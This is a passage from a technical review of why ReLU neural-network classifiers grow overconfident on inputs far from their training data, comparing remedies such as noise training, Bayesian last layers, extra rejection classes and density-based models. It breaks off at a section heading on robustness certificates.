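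Rising confidence can even be correct for the task a classifier is trained to do. Suppose two classes are equally common and follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means −1 and 1. The true log-odds of the second class at x are exactly 2x. At x = 10 its true probability exceeds 99.9999%, and a ReLU classifier that extrapolates linearly gives a similar result. Yet x = 10 is nine standard deviations from the nearer mean, so neither class would plausibly produce it. Softmax probabilities compare the classes, assuming that the input belongs to one of them. Hein and colleagues want a classifier to have low confidence wherever it has seen no data, as radial basis function networks do. That is sensible for a medical or driving system, but it requires more than correct class probabilities.

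Confidence falls on many unfamiliar inputs that do not lie far along a ray. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, rotated images, added noise to them, or replaced them with sketches and other renditions. As the inputs became less like the training data, predictions often moved towards the overall class frequencies, which are the best guess for a classifier that ignores its input. Unfamiliar inputs produced smaller values in the later layers than familiar ones did, so the biases largely determined the output.

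Rocha and colleagues reconcile this with divergence far away partly by noting that softmax outputs are bounded, but a bounded output can still tend to certainty, so this doesn't explain why confidence falls. The formula f(x) = Vx + a explains the fall better. For these unfamiliar inputs, Vx is small and a dominates. Scaling the same input by α multiplies Vx by α, so Vx eventually dominates. In a network without biases, f(αx) = αf(x), so a gap of 0.1 between two logits at x, which leaves the network uncertain, becomes a gap of 10 at 100x. The theoretical analysis of Kang and colleagues covers only inputs of length at most 1, which excludes this kind of scaling.

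## How confident real networks are far from their data

A ReLU classifier's confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray, but the input could need scaling by a little or by a factor of a million before the confidence gets close to 1. Hein and colleagues measured this factor for four ordinarily trained classifiers. One was a small convolutional network for MNIST, and the others were residual networks for the small colour images of SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs in 10 and 100 classes). Starting from an image x of uniform random noise, they searched for the smallest factor α ≥ 1 at which the confidence on αx reached 99.9%. They ran this search 10,000 times.

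| Training data | Test error | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% confidence after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51% | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 3.53% | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.87% | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.97% | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The factors are small, even though all four networks had weight decay, a training penalty on large weights that lowers confidence by itself.

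For the last column, Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled images back to the valid pixel range of 0 to 1, and almost all of them still received more than 95% confidence. But clipping moves an input off its ray. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values in uniform noise are clipped to 1, which leaves a nearly white picture with darker specks. At a factor of 28.1, 96% of the values are clipped. The networks' high confidence on these speckled white images is a real failure, but the theorem doesn't predict it.

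### What the pixel range rules out

An image with even one fully bright pixel can't be scaled up without leaving the valid range. For image classifiers, confidence on valid images unrelated to their task therefore matters more. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured this for ordinary networks as a baseline for their own training method.

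| Training data and network | Mean confidence on its own test images | On other image collections | On random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 99% | 27–82% | 11–27% |
| Fashion MNIST, ResNet-18 | 97% | 78–94% | 86–92% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 98% | 77–86% | 86–87% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 83% | 48–57% | 75–92% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 80% | 36–48% | not reported |

Confidence is usually lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, so on average it is far below the limit of 1. It is also far above the minimum of 1/K, which is 10% for CIFAR-10 and 0.1% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The gap in confidence is too small to separate familiar from unfamiliar images reliably. For the ResNet-50, a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet's own test images also accepts between 53% and 72% of the images from the five other collections.

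Average confidence on noise varies a lot between experiments. The CIFAR-100 network averaged 92% on one type of noise, which was higher than on its own test images. Hein and colleagues measured 61% with their own residual network and noise images. The MNIST network of Tang and colleagues was almost as uncertain on noise as a classifier can be.

These averages are a poor guide to the worst case. Hein and colleagues took blurred noise images and searched for changes of at most 0.3 per pixel value that would raise the confidence. Before the search, the mean confidence was between 46% and 83%, depending on the training data. Afterwards it rounded to 100% for all four networks, and the images still looked like noise. Tang and colleagues report confidence between 86% and nearly 100% for their baselines in a similar test.

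Images with many pixels can be far apart even when each pixel value is bounded. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 0.3 moves the image a distance of 0.3·√3072 ≈ 16.6. If the values range from 0 to 1, two images can be up to about 55 apart. A steep enough network can reach any confidence within that distance, so bounding the pixel values makes extreme confidence less common but doesn't rule it out.

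### Inputs with no upper limit

An input can be far from the training data because dates keep increasing or because someone enters a laboratory value in the wrong unit. For example, a typical level of creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, is around 1 milligram per decilitre, which is 88.4 micromoles per litre. If the training values have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, an entry of 88.4 is about 291 standard deviations above the mean. A classifier doesn't clip such values unless someone adds a step to do so.

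In their Alzheimer's study, Hoffmann and Klein trained a ReLU classifier on 942 observations from 2005 to 2008 to predict which of three disease stages each belonged to, then tested it on observations from later years. They measured its calibration error, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. The error was 0.10 on test data from the training years, 0.52 on 92 observations from 2016 to 2022, and 0.55 on 11 observations from 2023 to 2025.

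Hoffmann and Klein argue that a classifier can reach its limiting behaviour just a few years beyond the data. Judging by their own figures, the behaviour on real patients seems to have been less extreme. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy averaged over the three classes, was only 6% for 2016 to 2022. With three classes, at most 18% of its predictions were therefore correct. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the calibration error, which was 52%, so it was at most 18% + 52% = 70%. The classifier was usually wrong and much too confident, but on average it was far from certain. The date alone may not explain the drop in accuracy, because the patients had also aged by roughly a decade and their scans had changed.

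Their simulation, with ten disease stages and a model that also uses each patient's history, gave a similar result. Accuracy fell from 78% within the training period to 14% outside it. The calibration error outside was 0.64, so average confidence there was at most 78%. In both cases the main problem is that confidence did not fall along with accuracy.

### When near-certainty is correct

*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) compared several kinds of classifier on synthetic data with two inputs, two classes and known class probabilities. Both classes surround the origin evenly, but one spreads further out. The tails of the data start at a radius of about 20 or 30, depending on the data set. The comparison also included test points at radii of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000.

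Four of the six methods used ReLU networks, with three hidden layers of 200 units in the main experiments:

- an ensemble, which averages 20 separately trained networks
- an ensemble whose members each have a bias towards one class
- Monte Carlo dropout, which averages 200 predictions with randomly disabled units
- evidential deep learning, whose network outputs a distribution over class probabilities

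Far from the data, these methods nearly always gave one class a probability close to 1, with an uncertainty (the standard deviation of that probability) close to 0. The main exception was evidential deep learning, whose probabilities scattered around 0.9 on one data set. Networks trained with some settings gave less extreme probabilities, but they also did worse on ordinary test data.

A Gaussian process gave a probability of about 0.5 and a high uncertainty. It assumes that the logit gap is similar at nearby points, and that this similarity fades with distance. Far from all data it falls back on its initial assumption that the gap is equally likely to be positive or negative. The sixth method, a Dirichlet process mixture, models the density of the inputs as well as their classes. It also gave about 0.5 after training on few points, but drifted towards 1 as the training set grew. Grefsrud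 and colleagues suspect that numerical errors caused the drift.

It would be easy to conclude that the ReLU networks failed and the Gaussian process succeeded. However, the networks' class probabilities were almost exactly right. In one data set, the distances from the origin follow gamma distributions with shape 3 and scales 2 and 4, so the densities at radius r are r²e^(−r/2)/16 and r²e^(−r/4)/128. The true log-odds of the wider class are therefore

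r/4 − ln 8,

which is a straight line along every ray, as in the previous section's example with two normal distributions, so a ReLU network can extend it correctly. At r = 80 the log-odds are 17.9, a probability above 99.99999%. In the other data set the formula includes a logarithm of r, but the log-odds at r = 80 are still about 18.5. The Gaussian process's 0.5 is a poor estimate of the class frequency there, and its calibration scores were indeed worse in the tails. What the networks failed to report is that they had seen no data at that distance.

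Grefsrud and colleagues also tried a data set with two identical classes, where the true probability is 0.5 everywhere and any confidence is unjustified. Far from the data, the ensembles and dropout gave probabilities that varied greatly with the direction and the training settings. Evidential deep learning could produce 0.5, but with an uncertainty near zero, so its output didn't indicate that the input was unusual. The Gaussian process had the same problem on this data set, because its fitted variance shrank as the data grew. Only the Dirichlet process mixture combined a probability of about 0.5 with high uncertainty. These experiments all used two-dimensional toy data, and Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from them.

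### Why predictions can also revert to a constant

The strongest evidence for falling confidence comes from networks with many inputs. Kang and colleagues found that their classifiers often reverted to the class frequencies on unfamiliar inputs. They tested whether networks in general revert to their best constant output, the one with the lowest average training loss. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, that output is a probability of 10% for every class.

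For each shifted data set, a small classifier was trained to distinguish its inputs from the training inputs. The classifier scores 0.5 if it cannot tell the two sets apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly. As this score rose, the original network's predictions moved closer to the best constant. The trend appeared across eight data sets and three loss functions, in convolutional image networks and in DistilBERT, a text transformer. Adversarial inputs were an exception to the trend.

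One of the loss functions trains a network to predict a mean and a variance. As the inputs shifted, the predicted variance rose towards the best constant variance. Kang and colleagues point out that this rules out the simplest explanation, that the network's outputs just get smaller.

To learn why unfamiliar inputs produce smaller values in the later layers, Kang and colleagues followed the signal through a four-layer MNIST network and a ResNet for CIFAR-10. The shrinkage grew from layer to layer. Trained weight matrices respond strongly to only a few directions, and the features of training images lie mostly along those directions, while the features of shifted images do so less. They then computed the network's output with the features at a late layer set to zero, so that only the biases contribute, and found that it was close to the best constant prediction.

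This can happen in a network that obeys the theorem. For example, suppose the last layer of a two-class network receives two features, φ₁ and φ₂, and computes the logit gap 2φ₁ + 0.1.

| Features (φ₁, φ₂) | Logit gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training image: (5, 0) | 10.1 | 0.99996 |
| Shifted image: (0.2, 5) | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| Shifted image, 20 times larger: (4, 100) | 8.1 | 0.9997 |

The shifted image's feature vector is as long as the training image's, but it points in a direction that the last layer hardly uses, so the network stays uncertain until the image is scaled up. Rotating an image or redrawing it as a sketch mainly changes the direction of its features, whereas moving along a ray mainly changes their length. The score that Kang and colleagues used can't distinguish the two cases because it measures how easy a shift is to detect, not how far the inputs have moved. A sketch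 and an image made ten times brighter could both score 1.

The reversion is often incomplete. The CIFAR-10 network of Tang and colleagues had an average confidence of at least 77% on every unrelated image collection, far above the 10% that complete reversion would give. The best constant is also not always a cautious answer. If 98% of the patients in a training set are healthy, a network that reverts completely will classify an unfamiliar patient as healthy with 98% confidence. Rocha and colleagues make the related point that in regression, a plausible average arouses less suspicion than an absurdly large prediction.

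Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the loss so that the best constant prediction leads to the cautious action. Their networks predict the reward for each answer, which is 1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class gives an average reward of 0.1·1 − 0.9·4 = −3.5, below the 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverts to the best constant prediction abstains. They report good results on shifted data. But the predicted rewards are unbounded and become linear far enough along a ray, so the network can still predict a higher reward there for some class than for abstaining.

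### Batch and layer normalisation

Rocha and colleagues attribute the reversion partly to normalisation layers, which they say bound the values inside a network. This is true of layer normalisation but not of batch normalisation, the usual choice in ResNets. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each unit's value and divides the result by a standard deviation. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of inputs, but at test time the network normally uses fixed averages from training. The operation is then affine, so the network is still piecewise linear and the theorem still applies.

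Layer normalisation centres and scales each input's features using their own mean and standard deviation. Apart from a learned scale and shift, its output for m features has length at most √m, however large the input is. If the output layer comes directly afterwards, the gaps between logits are bounded too. With 512 features and two classes whose weight vectors differ by a vector of length 0.5, the gap can't exceed 0.5·√512 ≈ 11.3, ignoring biases, so the confidence stays below 99.999%.

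Such a ceiling prevents confidence from converging to 1 but allows it to be very high. Along a ray, the features before the normalisation eventually grow in proportion to α, so the normalised features usually approach a fixed vector. The confidence then approaches a fixed value, which may be high or low depending on the direction. The ceiling disappears if a residual connection carries the growing features around the last normalisation layer.

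Layer normalisation should also weaken the reversion to a constant, because it rescales shrunken features to their usual length. But it doesn't turn them towards the directions the next layer responds to, so the signal can still be weak. This may be why DistilBERT, which uses layer normalisation, followed the same trend as the image networks.

### Smooth and bounded activations

Nearly all the GELU networks of Rocha and colleagues grew linearly on both sides of the training interval, although a single GELU unit flattens out on one side. The reason is that units with opposite signs complement each other. With Φ the cumulative normal distribution, two units with input weights 1 and −1 add up to

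xΦ(x) − xΦ(−x) = x(2Φ(x) − 1),

which approaches |x| on both sides. A trained network normally contains units of both signs.

One of the networks, trained on x² between −3 and 3, had 34 hidden units with positive input weights and 30 with negative ones. Its slope settled at 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200, where x² is 40,000, it returned about 1,100. These were regression networks with a single input, so they show the shape of the tails but not how confident a GELU image classifier is.

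Sigmoid units, which use an S-shaped curve, level off on both sides, and so does a network made of them, though not necessarily near the values in its training data. The sigmoid network that Rocha and colleagues trained on the same task flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the largest target in the training interval was 9.

The same applies to tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. If the last hidden layer has 200 tanh units and the output weights for two classes differ by 0.05 on each, the logit gap can still reach 10, which gives a confidence of 99.995%. When Grefsrud and colleagues replaced ReLU with tanh, the estimated probabilities far from the data settled around 0.8 instead of 1. The true class probability there is almost 1, and they wanted an estimate of 0.5 where there is no data. On one data set, the ensembles' uncertainty increased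 with distance when there were at least 1,000 training points. On the other, it did not clearly increase, and the estimates varied widely with direction.

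## Models and training methods that lower confidence far away

Confidence tends to 1 along a ray because the gaps between the logits grow without bound. A remedy that only changes the weights that training finds usually leaves this growth in place, so confidence still tends to 1, but more slowly. To change the limit, a remedy must keep the gaps bounded, add uncertainty that grows at least as fast as the gaps, or add another output that grows faster than they do.

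### Training on noise

The most direct remedy is to include noise images in training and penalise confidence on them. Hein and colleagues call this confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). If p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class and c(z) the confidence at z, CEDA minimises

average of −ln p_y(x) over the training images + λ · average of ln c(Z) over noise images Z.

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second term is lowest when every class has probability 1/K. With λ = 1, half of each batch is noise. Hein and colleagues made the noise from random pixel values or from training images with shuffled pixels, then blurred the result and restored the contrast.

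A noise image with low confidence can still have neighbours with high confidence. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) therefore replaces ln c(Z) with

max ln c(u) over all u that differ from Z by at most 0.3 in every pixel value.

Training approximates this maximum with 40 steps of gradient ascent. The table gives the mean confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the lowest possible confidence is 0.1. The test on adversarial noise used 200 steps rather than 40.

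| Test inputs | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Adversarial examples | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

CEDA lowers confidence on the noise it was trained on, but it fails almost completely when someone searches nearby for inputs that produce high confidence. ACET keeps confidence low during this search, although a failed search doesn't prove that no confident input exists. Neither method increases test error on CIFAR-10 (8.87% for ordinary training and CEDA, 8.44% for ACET). However, they don't lower confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the training images much more than noise does.

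Both methods still produce ReLU networks, so the theorem applies to them. When Hein and colleagues repeated their scaling experiment with ACET, the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and from 28.1 to 49.8 for SVHN. They describe this factor as significantly higher with ACET, but for CIFAR-100 it was 9.9 with either kind of training. After clipping to the valid pixel range, the share of images with more than 95% confidence fell to 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and to zero for CIFAR-100, but only to 50.2% for SVHN.

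For MNIST, the median factor was 3 × 10¹⁵. With offsets near zero, the scale formula gives a slope of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the logits were practically flat along those rays.

Hein and colleagues conclude that only a change of architecture can remove the problem. This is slightly too strong, because some ReLU networks have low confidence in every direction without relying on exact cancellation. The logit gap

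10·ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))

is the tent function from the first section, built with two hidden layers. The second-layer unit is off on both sides of the tent, and it stays off far away if the weights change slightly. With d inputs, 2d first-layer units achieve the same in all directions. Suitable weights therefore exist, and the MNIST network may have come close to them. But the training loss contains no inputs beyond the pixel range, so nothing in it favours such weights.

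### Distances to training points

A radial basis function (RBF) network scores an input by its distances to the N training points x₁, …, x_N:

fₖ(x) = αₖ₁exp(−γ‖x − x₁‖²) + … + αₖ_N exp(−γ‖x − x_N‖²).

Training chooses the coefficients αₖₗ, and γ sets how quickly a training point's influence fades with distance. Far from all training points, every term is close to zero, so all the logits are nearly equal.

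Hein and colleagues make this precise. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point, and let A be the largest value, over all pairs of classes, of the sum of the absolute differences between their coefficients. No logit gap at x can exceed A·exp(−γr²). If this is at most ln(1 + Kε), every class has a probability within ε of 1/K. Solving for the distance gives

r² ≥ (1/γ)·ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)).

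For ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.64 is enough to keep every probability between 0.09 and 0.11. If A is a million instead, the distance rises only to 4.02.

This changes the limit completely and, unlike the ReLU theorem, gives one distance that works in all directions. However, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that related models, which also compare raw inputs by distance, tend to generalise poorly when the inputs have many dimensions. Many later methods therefore measure distance between the features that a neural network computes, so their confidence far from the training data again depends on how the network behaves there.

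### Averaging over uncertain weights

Training returns one set of weights, although many others would fit the data about as well. A Bayesian neural network instead uses a probability distribution over weights and averages the predictions. Kristiadi and colleagues showed in 2020 that, with two classes, a Gaussian distribution over the weights keeps confidence from approaching 1 as inputs move far from the training data, even if only the last layer's weights are uncertain.

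Let φ(x) be the features entering the last layer, so that the logit gap is w·φ(x). If w has mean μ and covariance matrix S, the gap is normally distributed with mean m = μ·φ(x) and variance s² = φ(x)ᵀSφ(x). There is no closed formula for the average of the sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) over this distribution, but a standard approximation is σ(z), where

z = m / √(1 + πs²/8).

Far along a ray, the features grow in proportion to α, say as αu. Then m grows like α(μ·u), and the standard deviation s grows like α√(uᵀSu). The factor α cancels, so z tends to

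√(8/π) · (μ·u) / √(uᵀSu).

The limiting confidence is therefore at most σ(‖μ‖/√(πλ/8)), where λ, the smallest eigenvalue of S, is the variance in the direction where the weights vary least. This bound is below 1 if λ is positive.

We can also understand the limit by drawing many weight vectors from the Gaussian. Each vector gives an ordinary ReLU classifier whose confidence tends to 1, but these classifiers don't all favour the same class. The limit is the share of classifiers that favour the more commonly chosen class.

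The altered tent network from an earlier section, whose middle output weight is −19.9 instead of −20, shows the effect. To the right of the data, its gap is 0.1x. If its three output weights are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap's standard deviation there grows like 0.173x, faster than its mean.

| x | Fixed weights | Gaussian weights | Gaussian weights and cubic variance |
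|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.663 | 0.631 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.715 | 0.566 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.715 | 0.507 |

The confidence at the centre of the data is unchanged, and the limit falls from 1 to 0.715. (The last column belongs to the 2021 extension below.)

The Gaussian usually comes from a Laplace approximation, which centres it on the trained weights and takes its spread from the curvature of the training objective. Where the objective is flat, the data constrain the weights only weakly, so the spread is large. The approximation needs no retraining. The predicted classes also stay the same, because z has the same sign as the original gap.

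However, the limit can still be close to 1. If the gap's mean is three times its standard deviation, the approximation gives a limit of 0.992. A wider prior on the weights lowers the limit, but it also lowers confidence on ordinary inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore chose the width using both validation data and noise images. They proved the result only for two classes because they didn't have a corresponding approximation for softmax. The argument based on drawing weight vectors suggests that the result also holds for more classes, provided the last-layer Gaussian has nonzero variance in every direction.

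### Making the uncertainty outgrow the gap

With Gaussian weights, the mean and the standard deviation of the gap both grow in proportion to the distance. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2021) traces this to the finite number of ReLUs. A finite network has a last bend along every ray, after which no new source of uncertainty appears.

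Their extension adds infinitely many ReLUs with random weights and bends spread evenly outwards from the origin. With one input, a ReLU that bends at c contributes a variance proportional to (x − c)² at any point x beyond c. Adding up the contributions of all bends between 0 and x gives

v ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = vx³/3,

where v sets the scale. The variance is now cubic, so the standard deviation grows like x^1.5 while the mean still grows like x. Their ratio tends to zero and the confidence to 0.5. The last column of the table uses v = 0.01. At x = 1 the additional variance is only 0.003, so predictions near the data hardly change.

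These infinitely many units don't need to be trained or stored. Together they form a Gaussian process whose variance has a simple formula, so a user can add random noise of that variance to each logit of an existing Bayesian network. Under two approximations (a linearised network and a formula like the one for z), Kristiadi and colleagues prove that, for any number of classes K, the confidence tends to 1/K along every ray from the origin. They assume that the data lie near the origin, which centring and scaling can ensure.

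They also scaled test images by factors up to 100. With the Laplace approximation alone, confidence stayed far above 10% on MNIST and slightly above the uniform value on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Adding the extension brought confidence down to the uniform value at a small scaling factor.

The cubic variance has little effect close to the data, where most unfamiliar images are. To handle these images, Kristiadi and colleagues added the same noise based on the hidden layers' features and tuned its scale on noise images. For each network, they set a threshold that accepted 95% of its own test images. At this threshold, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network accepted 38.9% of unrelated images, the Laplace approximation accepted 29.8%, and this extension accepted 24.2%. The tuning slightly worsened calibration on ordinary test images.

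### Why ensembles can still fail

Ulmer and Cinà prove that the uncertainty of an ensemble, or of a method that samples weights, tends to a fixed value as one input feature grows. They conclude that such methods cannot reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs, which seems to contradict the 2020 result. Their theorem covers confidence, entropy and two measures of disagreement between members. It assumes finitely many ReLU networks and, for each network, no zero entries in the matrix V of the outer region where the input ends up.

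| Model | Classes | What grows | Limit of the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite ensemble or sampled weights | Any number | One input | A constant, possibly 1 |
| Gaussian over the weights, averaged exactly | Two | All inputs | A constant below 1 |
| Gaussian plus cubic variance | Any number | All inputs | 1/K |

The first two results don't conflict, because both give a constant, which can be high or low. If 20 ensemble members each become certain, but 15 choose one class and 5 another, the average confidence tends to 0.75. If all 20 agree, it tends to 1 and every measure of disagreement tends to zero. Liu and colleagues likewise say that an ensemble inherits overconfidence its members share. Nothing in ordinary training makes the members disagree far from the data, and ensembles were nearly certain there in the previous section's experiments with synthetic data.

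Ulmer and Cinà's theorem limits what a Bayesian network achieves in practice, because most implementations average over a finite number of sampled weights. If 99% of the Gaussian's weight vectors lead to the same class, ten samples will all lead to that class about 90% of the time, and the computed confidence will then tend to 1 far from the data, whereas exact averaging would give 0.99.

Their plots for the two half-moons suggest that an ensemble's diversity affects its uncertainty. The uncertainty of an ordinary ensemble was constant over large areas. This was less apparent in an ensemble whose training encourages its members to differ. They say it is still an open question how the limiting value depends on diversity.

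Setting aside their behaviour far from the training data, ensembles gave mixed results on unfamiliar images in the 2021 experiments. On MNIST, an ensemble accepted 23.0% of unrelated images at the 95% threshold, compared with 28.2% for a single network. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble accepted 51.0%, compared with 38.9% for a single network.

### An extra class that grows faster

A classifier can also have an additional class for inputs that belong to none of the others. Adding an ordinary logit for it doesn't solve the problem, because far away the class with the steepest slope wins, and that may be any class. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, give the extra class the logit

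w₁φ₁(x)² + w₂φ₂(x)² + … + b,

where the φᵢ are the features entering the last layer and all the weights wᵢ are positive. Along a ray, the ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to α. If any feature keeps growing, the extra logit grows like α² and its probability tends to 1. They call the method PreLoad.

They prove that no original class's probability can approach 1, whatever network computes the features. For ReLU features, they also prove that the extra class has the highest probability far out along almost every ray if V, here the matrix for the features, has no identical rows. As stated, this condition often fails, because two features that are switched off both have a row of zeros. But the conclusion still holds if at least one feature grows along the ray. If all features are constant, as in the tent network with two hidden layers, the extra logit is also constant and may not be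 the largest.

The theorem does not give the distance beyond which the extra class wins. For example, if the highest ordinary logit is 0.5α and the extra one is 0.001α², the extra class wins only when α exceeds 500. For inputs closer to the data, PreLoad relies on training the extra class on 300,000 unrelated images. The table shows how many unfamiliar inputs several CIFAR-10 classifiers accepted at the 95% threshold. The far-away inputs are noise images multiplied by 10,000. Outlier Exposure resembles CEDA but trains on unrelated images instead of noise. DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) measures how common an input's features were in training.

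| Method | Far-away noise | Six other test collections |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 51.1% |
| Outlier Exposure | 100% | 11.7% |
| Extra class with an ordinary logit | 20% | 5.7% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 6.0% |
| DDU | 0% | 38.0% |

The figure of 20% is an average over five training runs. Its error bar of ±20 implies that the extra class failed completely in one run and worked perfectly in the other four. That fits the theory, since the steepest logit is a matter of chance. PreLoad's squares remove this randomness, but on the other collections it does no better than the ordinary extra class. PreLoad's good results there come from the unrelated training images. Outlier Exposure also helps on those collections, but far from the training data it does as badly as ordinary training.

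### Density in feature space

DDU is one of several methods that estimate a probability density over features. Because a density must integrate to 1, raising it around the training data lowers it elsewhere. *Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021) uses this to decide how much to trust a network.

An encoder turns the input into a short feature vector h. From h, one part of the model predicts class probabilities q, and another computes the density at h. A constant times this density is the evidence n, which acts like a number of observations. The final prediction is a weighted average of q and a prior q₀ chosen in advance:

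(n₀q₀ + nq) / (n₀ + n).

Suppose the prior is 0.5 for each of two classes, with weight n₀ = 1, and the network predicts 0.99 for the first class. With n = 99, the final probability of that class is 0.985. With n = 0.01, it is 0.505.

Charpentier and colleagues prove that with a ReLU encoder, the evidence tends to zero along almost every ray, so the prediction returns to the prior. They assume that the density has bounded derivatives and that V, now the encoder's matrix, has linearly independent rows in every linear region. The first condition rules out densities with spikes that get thinner with distance. The second ensures that the features go to infinity, but it is stronger than necessary, since one nonzero row is enough. If V is zero in an outer region, the features stop moving and the evidence stays constant there. The two-layer tent is therefore safe with an ordinary softmax but does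 not meet the condition for a density model.

The prior determines what the model returns to far from its training data. *PRESCRIBE*, which extends this method to gene experiments, uses the state of untreated cells as its prior. A prediction that switching off a gene has no effect can therefore mean either that it has none or that the model has learned nothing about the gene. The evidence distinguishes the two cases. The theorem is of limited help here because the inputs are genes, which cannot be multiplied by a large number.

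Density models are worse at rejecting unfamiliar inputs that aren't far away. In the comparison by Rashid and colleagues, DDU rejected all the far-away noise but accepted 38% of the other unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it accepted 47.7% of them, while an ordinarily trained network accepted 10.9%. Rashid and colleagues fitted the density to the features of an ordinarily trained network. The original DDU method also regularises the features, which might have improved the result.

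### Keeping different inputs apart

Measuring density or distance in feature space cannot detect an unfamiliar input whose features match those of a training image. Liu and colleagues call a model distance-aware if its uncertainty grows with an input's distance from the training data, under a suitable measure of distance. Their spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) constrains the hidden layers and replaces the usual output layer.

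The constraint, spectral normalisation, limits how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. In a residual network, it can also prevent features from collapsing. If a layer computes x + g(x), and g shrinks every distance to at most 0.9 times its size, then two inputs to the layer remain at least 0.1 times as far apart as before. But this guarantee weakens quickly with depth, and after ten such layers the factor is only 10⁻¹⁰. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs can't preserve all distances, even with the constraint.

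The output layer is an approximate Gaussian process. The original version, from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), computes many cosines of the features with random, frozen frequencies and adds them up with trained weights. Each cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the logits are bounded and the confidence can't tend to 1. Far from the training data, an exact Gaussian process whose similarity fades with distance would return to its prior, but a finite sum of cosines keeps oscillating. With many frequencies, though, the cosines should rarely line up.

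Liu and colleagues show in plots for the half-moons that both changes are necessary. Spectral normalisation alone left confidence high far from the data. The new output layer alone also left it high in some places, especially near a group of unfamiliar points, because the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapped. They report that SNGP did better than other single-network methods on image and language benchmarks.

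The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes several related methods. One of them, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), applies the RBF idea to features by measuring their distances to one centre per class, and uses a penalty to keep the features sensitive to changes in the input. The survey also repeats a 2022 warning that the reliability of such methods depends on architecture and training choices.

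The preprint *Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) aims to restore distance-awareness in spline networks with many inputs. Splines are piecewise polynomials joined at points called knots. The paper proposes comparing methods by the share of sampled directions in which uncertainty rises as an input moves away from the nearest knot. This measure ignores how much uncertainty rises, so a model whose uncertainty rose only from 1% to 2% could get a perfect score and still be far too confident.

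### Whether distance is the right signal

Liu and colleagues justify low confidence far from the training data with a worst-case argument. If nothing is known about the correct class, the uniform prediction has the smallest worst-case Brier score, which is the sum of squared errors over all classes. With two classes, for example, predicting 0.9 and 0.1 gives a score of 1.62 if the less likely class is correct, whereas predicting 0.5 for both gives 0.5 in either case. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is conservative, because real unfamiliar inputs are often related to familiar ones, as pickup trucks are to trucks.

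The 2026 paper *Exactness at Inference* objects that an input can be far from the training data and still have an answer that the data determine. In the paper's example, the target depends only on x² + y² and repeats with period 2π, and the training data cover 0.61 of one period. Given this rule, the training data contain the answer to 56.3% of the distant test queries. A detector based on the nearest training point rejected all of those queries, and an ensemble of six networks gave confident but wrong answers to them. A formula fitted to the training data answered them with an error of about 10⁻¹⁶.

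The objection is sound, but it depends on finding the right rule. Data that cover less than one period can't show that the pattern repeats, and no comparable formula is known for photographs. Without such a rule, a distance-aware model at least errs toward low confidence. Its confidence will sometimes be too low, as with the two normal distributions discussed earlier, where near-certainty far from the data is correct. A model can avoid this trade-off by reporting the class probabilities separately from the lack of nearby data. Evidence-based models such as Natural Posterior Network already compute both quantities.

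## What a robustness certificate says, near the data and far from it

One reason to trust a prediction, besides the network's confidence, is that a small change to the input wouldn't alter it. This can sometimes be proved for a ReLU network. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), people normally use the prediction if the proof succeeds and abstain otherwise. This rule is sensible near the training data, but far from the data it accepts inputs that belong to no class.

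### Robustness at a point

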